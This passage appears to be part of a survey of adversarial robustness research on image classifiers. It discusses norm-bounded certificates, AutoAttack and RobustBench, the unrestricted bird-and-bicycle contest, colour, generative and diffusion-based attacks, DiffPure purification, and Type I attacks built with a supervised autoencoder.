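and answer "bird" when the total is positive. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε can change the contribution of pixel i by at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the total can fall by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the score is higher than that, no perturbation in the ball changes the answer. With three pixels, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, the largest possible fall is 0.35, so a score of 0.5 is certified. One short calculation covers every image in the ball, because the attacker can change each pixel independently and the same limit applies to all of them.

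The arguments for deep networks are more elaborate but also use simple geometry. In randomized smoothing, the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images depends only on the $\ell_2$ distance between the two images, so a single radius covers perturbations in all directions.

This convenience influences how researchers test defences built on quite different ideas. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) designed a road-sign classifier around the meaning of the object. A US stop sign is octagonal, and an attacker who changes the shape too much arguably no longer has a stop sign. Their system therefore determines the shape from lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and then chooses among the signs with that shape. This check could in principle help against large, visible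 changes to the sign's surface, but the team measured robustness with the smoothing certificate, which assumes an $\ell_2$ bound. They acknowledged that attackers can exceed such bounds but left those attackers out of scope, remarking that "even in such a simple setting, progress has been limited".

A certificate against an unrestricted attacker would have to prove that the classifier agrees with the oracle on every image that people can label. Nobody can write down that set of images or the oracle's answers, so there is no precise statement to prove. Existing certificates do not provide this guarantee. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) notes that attackers can bypass certified defences with perturbations outside the pixel norm ball.

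### One number and a shared benchmark

With a fixed norm bound, researchers can rank imperfect defences by a single percentage, their robust accuracy. Without the bound, an attacker who knew of one mistake could submit the same image every time. Every classifier with even one error would then score 0%, so the measure could not rank them.

But a common number is of little use if every laboratory measures it differently, so researchers tried several ways of making results comparable. In AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, attackers looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool a classifier. The website RobustML collected claims about defences together with evaluations by outsiders. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), neither approach was enough, because contests had deadlines and could record only the best defences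 of the moment, and outsiders submitted evaluations to RobustML too rarely.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They first improved projected gradient descent, which usually takes steps of constant size regardless of progress. Their version starts with steps of twice the budget and halves the step size at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss. It then restarts from the best image it has found.

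They also replaced the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient contains the factor $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a very confident network, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein's alternative for a correctly classified image is

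$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three highest class scores in order. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give −0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000.

AutoAttack combines two of these improved attacks, one with each loss, with two older attacks. One of the older attacks looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The other, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but two of them, and the reduction was more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

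RobustBench, which appeared later in 2020, made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. It fixes the perturbation budgets in advance at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) or 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each on only the images that survived the previous ones, so an image counts as correct only if it survives all four. They also accept results from outside attacks and list the lowest accuracy found. An early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard ranked its top two models at 66.56% and 65.87%, a margin so small that only a precisely specified test can separate them.

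This precision meant excluding some defences. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure during classification. The second condition rules out randomized smoothing in its usual form, which samples fresh noise for each image. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defence. They also describe robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

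Researchers still use standard norm-bounded tests. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures vulnerability to adversarial examples with AutoAttack at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks. MaungMaung and colleagues (2023) knew about unrestricted attacks but tested their defence with AutoAttack because they considered norm-bounded attacks "well-defined".

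### A contest without the bound

In September 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI announced a contest that had none of the four conveniences. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed the simplest task they could find that still required machine learning, which was to decide whether a photograph shows a bird or a bicycle. People find the task easy, and ordinary classifiers can classify normal test images with perfect accuracy.

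Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a new photograph, a photorealistic computer rendering or the output of a generative model. They would have full access to the defender's code and trained model. The defender's classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it would lose if it confidently misclassified even one valid image. To prevent defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. The detailed rules were stricter, since a model could abstain on at most 20% of the clean images and had to classify the rest perfectly.

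The contest needed human judges to label the images because it had no norm bound, under which an altered image is assumed to keep the original's label. At least three people would judge each image, and it would count only if all of them were certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and could not be a toy, painting or sculpture. Because people had to check every submission, the organisers planned to limit each team to ten a day. AutoAttack, by contrast, can try about 6,900 altered versions of a single test image if none of its searches succeeds early. Contestants could run similar searches privately, but only the judges could confirm that a result was valid.

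There was also no certificate or percentage by which to rank the defences. Instead, the organisers would "stake" promising entries by offering a small cash prize to the first team to break each one. The first staked defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool. Survival for 90 days is weaker evidence than a proof because it depends on how many skilled attackers try, and the prizes were meant to encourage them.

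Before opening this contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, their public code repository, these consisted of:

- 1,000 images from SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, within an $\ell_\infty$ ball
- 1,000 rotated and shifted images, which the attacker finds by trying a grid of possibilities
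- 100 images from the Boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions, within an $\ell_2$ ball

Two of the three attacks were therefore norm-bounded, and all three started from images that already had labels. Even researchers who wanted to move beyond norm-bounded attacks began with tests that a computer could score automatically.

The leaderboard gives the accuracy of each model when it abstains on 20% of the images:

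| Model | Clean | Rotated and shifted | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato claimed that their entry, a form of adversarial training, had solved the warm-up. The organisers had taken SPSA, one of the attacks, from a paper on which Uesato was lead author.

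A perfect score on fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted ones. Brown and colleagues had already shown this by building a trivial defence that completely stopped both norm-bounded attacks. It added a little random noise to the image and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the border between the two classes, so the Boundary attack could not follow it, and the rounding removed the small differences in output that SPSA needs. Neither step made the classifier better at recognising birds. Qin and Uesato's entry may well have been much more robust than this defence, but the warm-up could not show how it would perform against an attacker who was free to choose new images.

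The full contest appears never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, preserves a status note from April 2020 in which the organisers said they were verifying Qin and Uesato's submission and preparing to launch the full contest. The entry, last updated in July 2024, dates the latest code change to September 2020. The organisers do not explain the delay, which may have had more to do with staff or money than with the difficulty of the task, so the failure to launch is weak evidence of how hard the task was. The rules are better evidence because they show how much human work was needed to replace a single inequality. A later contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), allowed large, visible changes, but its entrants competed on attacks rather than defences.

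### The additional obstacle for Type I defences

Defending against Type I attacks is even harder, because the defender needs examples in which the true label has changed. In a Type II attack, the network's gradient can be used to change its answer, and a small norm bound stands in for checking that the true label stays the same. In a Type I attack, it is easy to check that the network's answer stays the same, but the true label has to change, and the oracle that determines it has no gradient.

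A minimum distance cannot stand in for that condition the way a maximum distance does for Type II. A shifted 3 can be far from the original and still be a 3, and a 3 under heavy random noise may not be a digit at all. The defender needs an image that is clearly a different digit, such as an 8, and needs to know which digit it is.

Tramèr and colleagues' method for making such images on MNIST shows how much work this takes. They start with a digit and search for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then group the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and try copying different combinations of clusters into the original. They use a generative model to score how plausible each result is as a digit of the new class, so that a person doesn't have to inspect every combination, but people still have to check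 the final images. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, human evaluators agreed on a new label for only 55 of 100 images. A defender who trained on all 100 without checking them would give the network many doubtful or wrong labels.

The search also takes minutes per image, although Tramèr and colleagues did not try to speed it up. At one minute per image, making one altered copy of every MNIST training image would take 1,000 hours on one machine. A defender could reuse those copies, since the method does not depend on the network under attack. But adversarial training is effective because it searches for new examples against the network after every update, and a fixed set of copies would not do this. The method also compares images pixel by pixel, which makes sense for centred digits but much less for photographs.

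### Rotations and patches are also easy to search

If norm balls became standard because they are tractable, other tractable sets should have become equally standard. Rotations are an obvious candidate, because a small rotation of a photograph keeps its true label. An attacker who can rotate and shift an image chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Twenty angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts give 500 images, few enough to test them all.

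In this respect, rotations are easier to handle than a norm ball. Brown and colleagues remark that adding noise and hiding gradients could not defeat the rotation attack, because the attack tries every option on a grid. This exhaustive search also gives an exact result for that grid, expressed as a single percentage, without any special theory. All four properties in the explanation therefore hold for small rotations at least as well as for norm balls.

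Patches are nearly as convenient. Suppose an attacker may put any pattern inside a small square in the corner of an image. After each gradient step, the search restores the pixels outside the square and clips the brightness values inside it to the valid range. This projection is as simple as the one for an $\ell_\infty$ ball. If the square does not cover the object, the true label stays the same, even though the change may be conspicuous and large in every norm.

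Defenders can also combine such sets. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit and then adds an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. For each image, they sampled ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent from each, and trained on the most damaging result. This took 400 gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for a purely norm-bounded attack of the same kind, which is computationally demanding but feasible.

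The objection is partly right. Tractability explains why researchers prefer a limited, clearly specified set of changes to an unrestricted attacker, but not why they choose norms in particular. Norms do have some advantages of their own. They apply to any numerical input, including sound recordings, whereas a rotation makes sense only for an image. A norm ball also allows changes in every direction, so it is a less specialised test than one that varies only three numbers for position and angle.

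Precedent probably mattered as well. The 2013 discovery that started the field concerned tiny pixel changes, and later researchers had good reason to keep to that setting so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Each paper that did so gave later researchers another reason to do the same. Croce and colleagues say they began RobustBench with the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms because these were the most studied, and they took their perturbation budgets from the existing literature. Chandrasekaran and colleagues justified their choice of an $\ell_2$ certificate partly on the grounds that many attacks use an $\ell_2$ bound.

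## Large changes that keep the true class

A small norm bound is one way to ensure that an attack keeps the true label, but many far larger changes also keep it. An attacker can tilt a photograph, change its colours, scribble in its margins or replace it with a new picture of the same kind of object. Most of these unrestricted Type II attacks have worked well against defences designed for norm balls. The evidence is stronger for simple images, which people checked, than for recent work on photographs.

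### Position, colour and texture

The simplest attacks move the picture, which can change its pixels a lot even when people barely notice. Jabary (2025) points out in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* that rotating an image by a few degrees, or photographing the subject from a different angle, can be enough to cause a misclassification. In the warm-up for the bird-and-bicycle contest, rotations and shifts roughly halved one undefended network's accuracy.

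Colour attacks can be even larger in pixel terms. One method converts each pixel's red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts the hue and saturation. This could turn a pure red car pure green. The red and green values of the bodywork would change by the full brightness range, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change would be 1, the largest possible, but the picture would still show a car. Texture attacks alter an image's surface patterns or style, and shape attacks bend the image slightly.

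Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, compared several of these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They altered the photographs to fool an ordinary vision transformer, a common kind of image network, then tested them on networks that the attack had not used. The table shows the share that these networks misclassified, including photographs they would have got wrong anyway.

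| Attack | Nine undefended networks (average) | Adversarially trained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| SAE (hue and saturation) | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| NCF (colour) | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| ColorFool (colour) | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| cAdv (colour) | 24.6% | 20.6% |
| tAdv (texture) | 24.5% | 11.3% |

The comparison is rough because the networks differ in more than their training. Still, the adversarially trained network did much better than the others against the texture attack, but no better against three of the four colour attacks. A likely reason is that recolouring changes whole regions by a large amount, which adversarial training in a small norm ball never covers, while a texture attack makes finer changes, closer to the perturbations used in training.

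### Drawing on the background

Gilmer and colleagues tried two attacks on the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. As of July 2018, nobody had broken this network within its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants to get a prohibited picture of a particular person past an automatic filter, and who must keep the person recognisable but has no reason to hide the alteration. On MNIST, the equivalent rule is that the digit must stay clear.

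Their first attack changes only the background. They defined the foreground as every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, so a single bright pixel adds itself and up to twelve neighbours to the foreground. The attacker may set every other pixel to any value. The network's accuracy under this attack was 0%.

A norm ball big enough to include these attacks would also include images of other digits, so using a larger ball would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues therefore concluded that better defences within the usual rules were unlikely to help. Their definition of the background works only for MNIST, but they suggest that an attacker could mark the background of a photograph by hand.

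The second attack draws a line across the digit at a random angle and tries again if the classifier still answers correctly. It uses no information about the network's parameters, design or training data, and it needed a median of six attempts. If every line were equally likely to succeed, each would have about an 11% to 13% chance. The network would then have a respectable average accuracy, classifying almost nine in ten randomly scribbled digits correctly, even though an attacker would usually need only a few tries.

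The true label probably survives the background attack, which leaves the digit and a margin around it untouched. This is less certain for the line attack, since a stroke across a 1 might make it look like a 4 or a 7. Jabary later covered photographs with geometric masks modelled on hCaptcha puzzles, which websites use to keep out bots. He reports misclassification rates comparable to those of existing attacks, with much less computation.

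### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues searched for classifier mistakes among newly generated images instead of starting from a photograph. Their generator g takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, and returns an image. The list z gives the image's coordinates in the latent space. For a fixed class such as "3", different values of z should give different handwritten 3s.

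They trained this generator together with a discriminator, which learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, and an auxiliary classifier c, which learned to predict the class of both kinds of image. Training adjusted the generator until the discriminator classified its images as real and c assigned them the requested class.

To attack a classifier f, they choose a source class, such as 3, and a target class, such as 8. They then look for a z that makes the generator draw a 3 that f calls an 8. The search has four steps:

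1. Draw a random starting point $z^0$ and generate an image of the source class from it.
2. Work out how each coordinate of z affects the loss, and change z slightly to lower it. The images change only through the generator.
3. Repeat this 100 to 500 times, depending on the experiment. If f still does not give the target answer, return to the first step with a new $z^0$.
4. Ask people what the finished image shows.

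The loss is a weighted sum of three terms,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2.$$

The first term is the attack itself,

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

It falls as f assigns more probability to the wrong class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.

The second term keeps each search near its own starting point, so that the attack images vary,

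$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\},$$

where m is the number of latent coordinates. With ε = 0.1, a coordinate that moves by 0.08 adds nothing, while one that moves by 0.15 adds 0.05 to the sum. The term is a penalty and not a strict limit, and it applies to latent coordinates, so the pixels can change a great deal.

The third term is meant to preserve the true label,

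$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c\big(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

This term rises when the auxiliary classifier, c, no longer labels the image a 3. Song and colleagues hoped that c and f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so that c would still assign the right class to an image that fooled f. But their published settings give the term a weight of zero in all the MNIST experiments and 100 on the other two datasets. On MNIST, the search relied on the generator to draw the requested digit, and only the human judges checked that it had.

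A second version of the attack also adds pixel noise to the generated image, limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. The search adjusts the noise and z together.

Song and colleagues explain the attack with the same reasoning others had used for small pixel perturbations. If a classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, many tiny changes in the harmful direction can have a large combined effect. The generator and classifier together map the latent vector z to a score, and if this mapping is roughly linear, small changes to many coordinates of z can likewise add up to a wrong answer.

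### What people saw in the generated images

The experiments used MNIST digits, house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and celebrity faces from CelebA, which the classifier had to label as male or female. Song and colleagues chose these tasks because people find them easier and less ambiguous than CIFAR-10. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official label.

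The targets included three adversarially trained networks and two certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. The table gives the results without added pixel noise.

| Target | Data | Norm-bounded attack succeeds | Generated images with the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
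| Kolter and Wong, certified | MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns measure different things. A norm-bounded attack is given one starting image and fails if it finds no misclassified image nearby. Song and colleagues' search can restart until it finds a mistake, so the classifier is wrong on every image the search returns. Their success rate is the share of these images that people gave the intended label. For the certified networks, it is based on 1,000 images per digit, or 10,000 per defence. An 88.8% success rate therefore means that an attacker can keep producing recognisable digits that the classifier misclassifies, not that it gets 88.8% of all possible digits wrong.

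The rate also varied widely by digit. Against the Raghunathan network, people accepted 96.8% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% of the intended 1s. Without human judges, the attack would have appeared to succeed every time, although more than half of the intended 1s were something else or unreadable.

The majority rule was fairly lenient. A three-to-two vote was enough, though it would have failed the 70% threshold that Tramèr and colleagues later used. All five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the generated images, depending on the dataset. If only unanimous images counted, the success rates would fall to around half, still far above the 5.8% limit on norm-bounded attacks against Kolter and Wong's network.

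Results from other classifiers are further evidence that the images kept their class. Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled the Mądry network, removed those that people had rejected, and gave the rest to other networks. An undefended network with the same design classified 95.1% of them correctly, and one with a different design 92.7%. The search had not used either network, so their agreement with the human judges makes it unlikely that the digits were simply illegible. The two certified networks did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%, so training for small perturbations had not made them better at classifying these unusual digits and may have made them worse. When the attack also used pixel noise, the undefended networks were less accurate too, at 78.3% and 73.8%.

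An attacker could also have fooled the certified networks with an ordinary attack and a larger budget. Budgets of 0.31 and 0.2 gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%, close to those of the generated images. But when workers saw one of these images beside a real digit, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for generated images. Guessing would give 50%. Most generated digits could therefore fool the classifier without passing as genuine, which matters only if the attacker needs to avoid suspicion.

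### Why the certificates still hold

Kolter and Wong's method certifies a network on 94.2% of the MNIST test images at a perturbation budget of 0.1, yet Song and colleagues produced thousands of digits that the same network misclassified. Both results can be correct because they concern different images.

If a test image of a 7 is certified, the network is guaranteed to return 7 for every image that differs from it by at most 0.1 at each pixel. A generated 7 that the network calls a 9 must therefore differ from every certified 7 by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. Generated images can easily meet this condition, because two people's handwritten 7s usually differ by much more.

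The certified balls therefore cover only a tiny part of the set of recognisable 7s, even if nearly every test image has a ball around it. Song and colleagues do not claim to have broken the certificates, since they consider a different threat model. Their result shows that high certified accuracy on the test set does not imply high accuracy on other legible digits that an attacker can find.

### Attacks with diffusion models

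Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images than the generators of 2018. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. To create an image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many attacks use DDIM, a deterministic version of this process, because an attacker can also run it approximately in reverse. Running it in reverse on a photograph gives a noisy latent image, $z_T$, from which the model can nearly reconstruct the photograph.

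The attacker can then change $z_T$ and run the model forwards again. Jiang and colleagues do this with an update much like projected gradient descent,

$$z_T\leftarrow\Pi\big(z_T+\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big),$$

where m is a running total of recent gradients, μ is the step size and Π returns $z_T$ to a ball around its starting value. They take ten steps of 0.04 in a ball of radius 0.4. This "unrestricted" attack does have a budget, but the budget limits the latent image and leaves the pixels free. Song and colleagues began from random coordinates, whereas this search begins from a particular photograph and should produce something that resembles it.

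Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the latent $z_T$ can severely alter the content of the picture. They therefore first adjust a small set of extra parameters in the diffusion model until it tends to reproduce the photograph even from a disturbed $z_T$. They then search for an image that fools a surrogate, a network to which the attacker has full access, and also steer the individual denoising steps towards a wrong answer. Their stronger version, APA-GC, calculates the gradient through all ten denoising steps, while APA-SG approximates it with less computation.

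APA-GC, with an ordinary vision transformer as the surrogate, made nine other undefended networks misclassify 74.8% of the photographs on average. Its success rate was 72.5% against an adversarially trained Inception network, an older kind of image classifier, but 42.1% against the adversarially trained vision transformer. ACA, an earlier diffusion attack, reached 58.7%, 59.8% and 51.1% in the same three tests.

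Jiang and colleagues conclude that existing defences remain ineffective against unrestricted attacks, but their results are more mixed. The adversarially trained transformer still got 42.1% of the photographs wrong, about five times its normal error, but it was much harder to fool with APA-GC than the undefended networks were. It may have done better because APA-GC combines visible changes with fine patterns similar to ordinary adversarial noise, which adversarial training does suppress. The attacks were also fixed and made against an undefended surrogate, so an attacker with access to the defended network could probably do better.

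### Starting from a description

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start their attack from a written description, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", instead of a photograph. They try to generate an image of a canoe that the classifier does not recognise as a boat.

They search while the diffusion model is removing the noise. A half-finished image is too noisy to classify reliably, so they first make a quick preview of the finished picture, using up to four large denoising steps. They measure how wrong the classifier is on the preview, adjust the noisy image to make it more wrong, and continue with the next ordinary denoising step. In one test with a vision transformer as the surrogate, the success rate was 43.3% without previews and 60.1% with previews made in four large steps.

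The attack also generates a second image, or twin, from the same description without trying to fool the classifier. During the search, the attack limits the $\ell_2$ distance between the two noisy images so that the attacked one doesn't differ too much from its twin. Afterwards, the twin helps to show whether the attack caused the error. Hu and colleagues count a success only if the classifier gets the twin right and the attacked image wrong, and they divide the number of successes by the number of twins it gets right.

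Confusion between similar classes can also inflate a success rate. ImageNet has separate classes for the great white shark and the tiger shark. A standard test counts mistaking one for the other as a successful attack, but few users would consider this a serious failure. Hu and colleagues therefore added a stricter test in which the answer must fall outside a broader category, such as "boat". With a small standard network as the surrogate, the average success rate over six networks was 62.0% on the original classes and 47.9% on the broader ones. The six networks were standard models without special defences, so these figures show how well the search works but are little evidence about adversarial training or certification.

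Hu and colleagues also generated three-dimensional objects and reported a 92.2% attack success rate on videos of them. But the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked objects, so the 92.2% applies to about a fifth of them. They acknowledge that this baseline is low because 3D generation is still immature.

### When purification increases the success rate

Purification is a defence that processes an image before it reaches the classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the adversarial changes too. *NatADiff* (2025) tested DiffPure on images from ACA and found that the attack's average success rate over nine networks rose from 52.9% to 57.3%.

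The average combines two opposite effects. DiffPure reduced the attack's success rate from 78.8% to 60.8% on the surrogate that the attack had used, but raised it on each of the other eight networks, from an average of 49.6% to 56.8%. DiffPure seems to have removed some changes that worked only on the surrogate, while making the images harder for the other networks to classify.

Interpreting such a rise also requires knowing how many clean images the purifier damages. Jiang and colleagues tested the adversarially trained Inception network with and without DiffPure, and they report this number.

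| Attack | Error without DiffPure | Error with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| SAE (hue and saturation) | 25.7% | 39.8% |
| NCF (colour) | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| DiffPGD-MI (pixel perturbation, then diffusion) | 32.1% | 27.4% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| APA-GC (diffusion) | 72.5% | 71.2% |

DiffPure lowered the network's accuracy on clean photographs from 93.2% to 84.6%, a net loss of about 9% of the images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly. If DiffPure did the same to the ACA images and repaired none of them, the network would lose about 9% of the 40.2% it had classified correctly, and its error would rise from 59.8% to about 63.5%. The reported error is 63.7%, so the result is consistent with DiffPure giving no protection against the attack.

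The same calculation gives about 33% for SAE and 34% for NCF, but the actual errors were close to 40% for both. DiffPure apparently harmed recoloured photographs more than clean ones. It helped only slightly against APA-GC, and somewhat more against DiffPGD-MI, which starts by adding a norm-bounded perturbation to the pixels, the kind of change DiffPure was designed to remove.

Research on purifiers supports this interpretation. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as moving adversarial inputs back towards the set of natural-looking images. An image that an attacker made with a diffusion model may already belong to that set, in which case the purifier would do little to change the part that fools the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that diffusion purifiers also make strong, structured changes to clean images,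 and *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns that such changes can remove information the classifier needs.

In an example from *Divide and Conquer* (2025), DiffPure left some of the adversarial perturbation in place at a low noise setting. At twice that setting, it began to change the content of the image, which no longer moved towards its original class. Some of the classifier's errors at the higher setting might therefore occur because the purifier has turned the image into a picture of something else.

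### Whether the true class survived

When changes to an image aren't limited by a small norm bound, someone has to check that they haven't altered its true class. The methods of checking have become less direct since 2018.

Song and colleagues asked people what their images showed. Jiang and colleagues relied mainly on automatic measures of how closely the attacked image resembles the original, and included examples for readers to inspect. Hu and colleagues used no human judges and compared each attacked image with its unattacked version. They avoided using another network to name the object because the attack might fool that network too. A local comparison of two similar images is probably harder to fool, but it does not establish what people would call the attacked image.

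The search looks for any image that the classifier labels differently from the intended class, so it can succeed by changing the object into something else. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can raise its success rate by letting the image drift away from the original. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with searches through a long chain of denoising steps: when the classifier's label doesn't match the description, it can be hard to tell whether the attack has fooled the classifier or the image generator. They blame this for the poor match between description and image in SD-NAE, an earlier attack.

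Song and colleagues argued that the generator should usually be more reliable than the classifier. The generator turns a few latent coordinates into many pixels, while the classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Under strong assumptions, a small change to the input has less effect on a function with few inputs and many outputs. Human judgements of digits and faces gave this argument some support, but Song and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks that are easy for people. It is much harder to judge whether an altered photograph still belongs to one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, since colour alone might distinguish two species of bird.

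Class changes are unlikely to explain all of the recent results, because an attack can evidently have a high success rate without changing the images' appearance much. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that changes the diffusion model's text prompt instead of $z_T$. Its images were much closer to the originals than ACA's, scoring 0.09 against 0.37 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. This version still succeeded slightly more often than ACA with the same surrogate, at 62.1% against 59.5%.

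Song and colleagues' rejection rates give a rough idea of the possible error. In their tests without pixel noise, people rejected between 9% and 16% of the images that had fooled the classifier. If people rejected 15% of APA-GC's successes against the Inception network, its success rate would fall from 72.5% to about 62%, still far above the network's 6.8% error on clean photographs. The rejection rate could be higher for photographs, but about 66 of every 100 altered photographs would have to lose their original class to bring the success rate down to the clean error rate. The ranking of the attacks is less certain, because APA-GC leads ACA on that network by less than 13 percentage points, and a difference in how often the two attacks change the true class could account for much of that lead.

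## Large changes that alter the true class but not the model's answer

A Type I attack changes what a picture shows without changing the classifier's answer. Tang and colleagues did this for digits and faces, and the altered images got past defences that worked well against small perturbations. Their tests were small and used networks that are now old. Few researchers have followed up on this work directly, although vision scientists have found a closely related failure in many more networks.

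### Turning a 4 into a 5

The generative model that Tang and colleagues searched for Type I examples is a supervised variational autoencoder, which has four parts:

- The encoder compresses an image into latent coordinates, z. Training keeps these coordinates close to a standard bell-curve distribution.
- The decoder turns the coordinates back into an image.
- A classifier learns to predict the image's label from z, so the coordinates have to carry information about the class. This is the "supervised" part.
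- A discriminator learns to distinguish the coordinates of real images from random ones.

The attack starts from the coordinates of a correctly classified image of class y, such as a 4. The attacker picks a new class y′, such as 5, and repeatedly adjusts z to lower the loss

$$J=J_2(z,y')+\alpha\,(1-D(z))+\gamma\|z\|_2+k_t\,J_1(\mathrm{dec}(z),y).$$

The first term, $J_2$, falls as the autoencoder's own classifier becomes more confident that z represents a 5. The discriminator's score D(z) is high when z resembles the coordinates of a real image. The third term keeps z from growing too large. The last term, $J_1$, is low when the attacked classifier still assigns the decoded image to class 4.

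The autoencoder's classifier is reliable only for coordinates like those it was trained on. For other coordinates, it might return "5" even if they decode to a smudge. The discriminator keeps z near the coordinates of real images, which makes it more likely that the decoder produces a proper digit.

The two main aims conflict, since the more the image looks like a 5, the less likely the attacked classifier is to call it a 4. The weight $k_t$ manages this conflict by changing after every step,

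$$k_{t+1}=k_t+\eta\left(\beta J_1-J_2+\max\{J_1-\hat J_1,\,0\}\right),$$

where η is a step size, β is 0.001 and $\hat J_1$ is a target for the attacked classifier's loss, which is 0.01 for digits. The weight starts at zero, cannot go below it and has a small maximum.

Suppose the image starts as a clear 4, so that $J_1$ is about 0 and $J_2$ is 5. The bracket is then about −5, so the weight stays at zero and the search only pushes the image towards a 5. Suppose $J_2$ later falls to 0.1 while $J_1$ rises to 3, because the attacked classifier's output has changed too. The bracket is now about 2.9, so the weight grows and the search starts to push the classifier's answer back towards "4".

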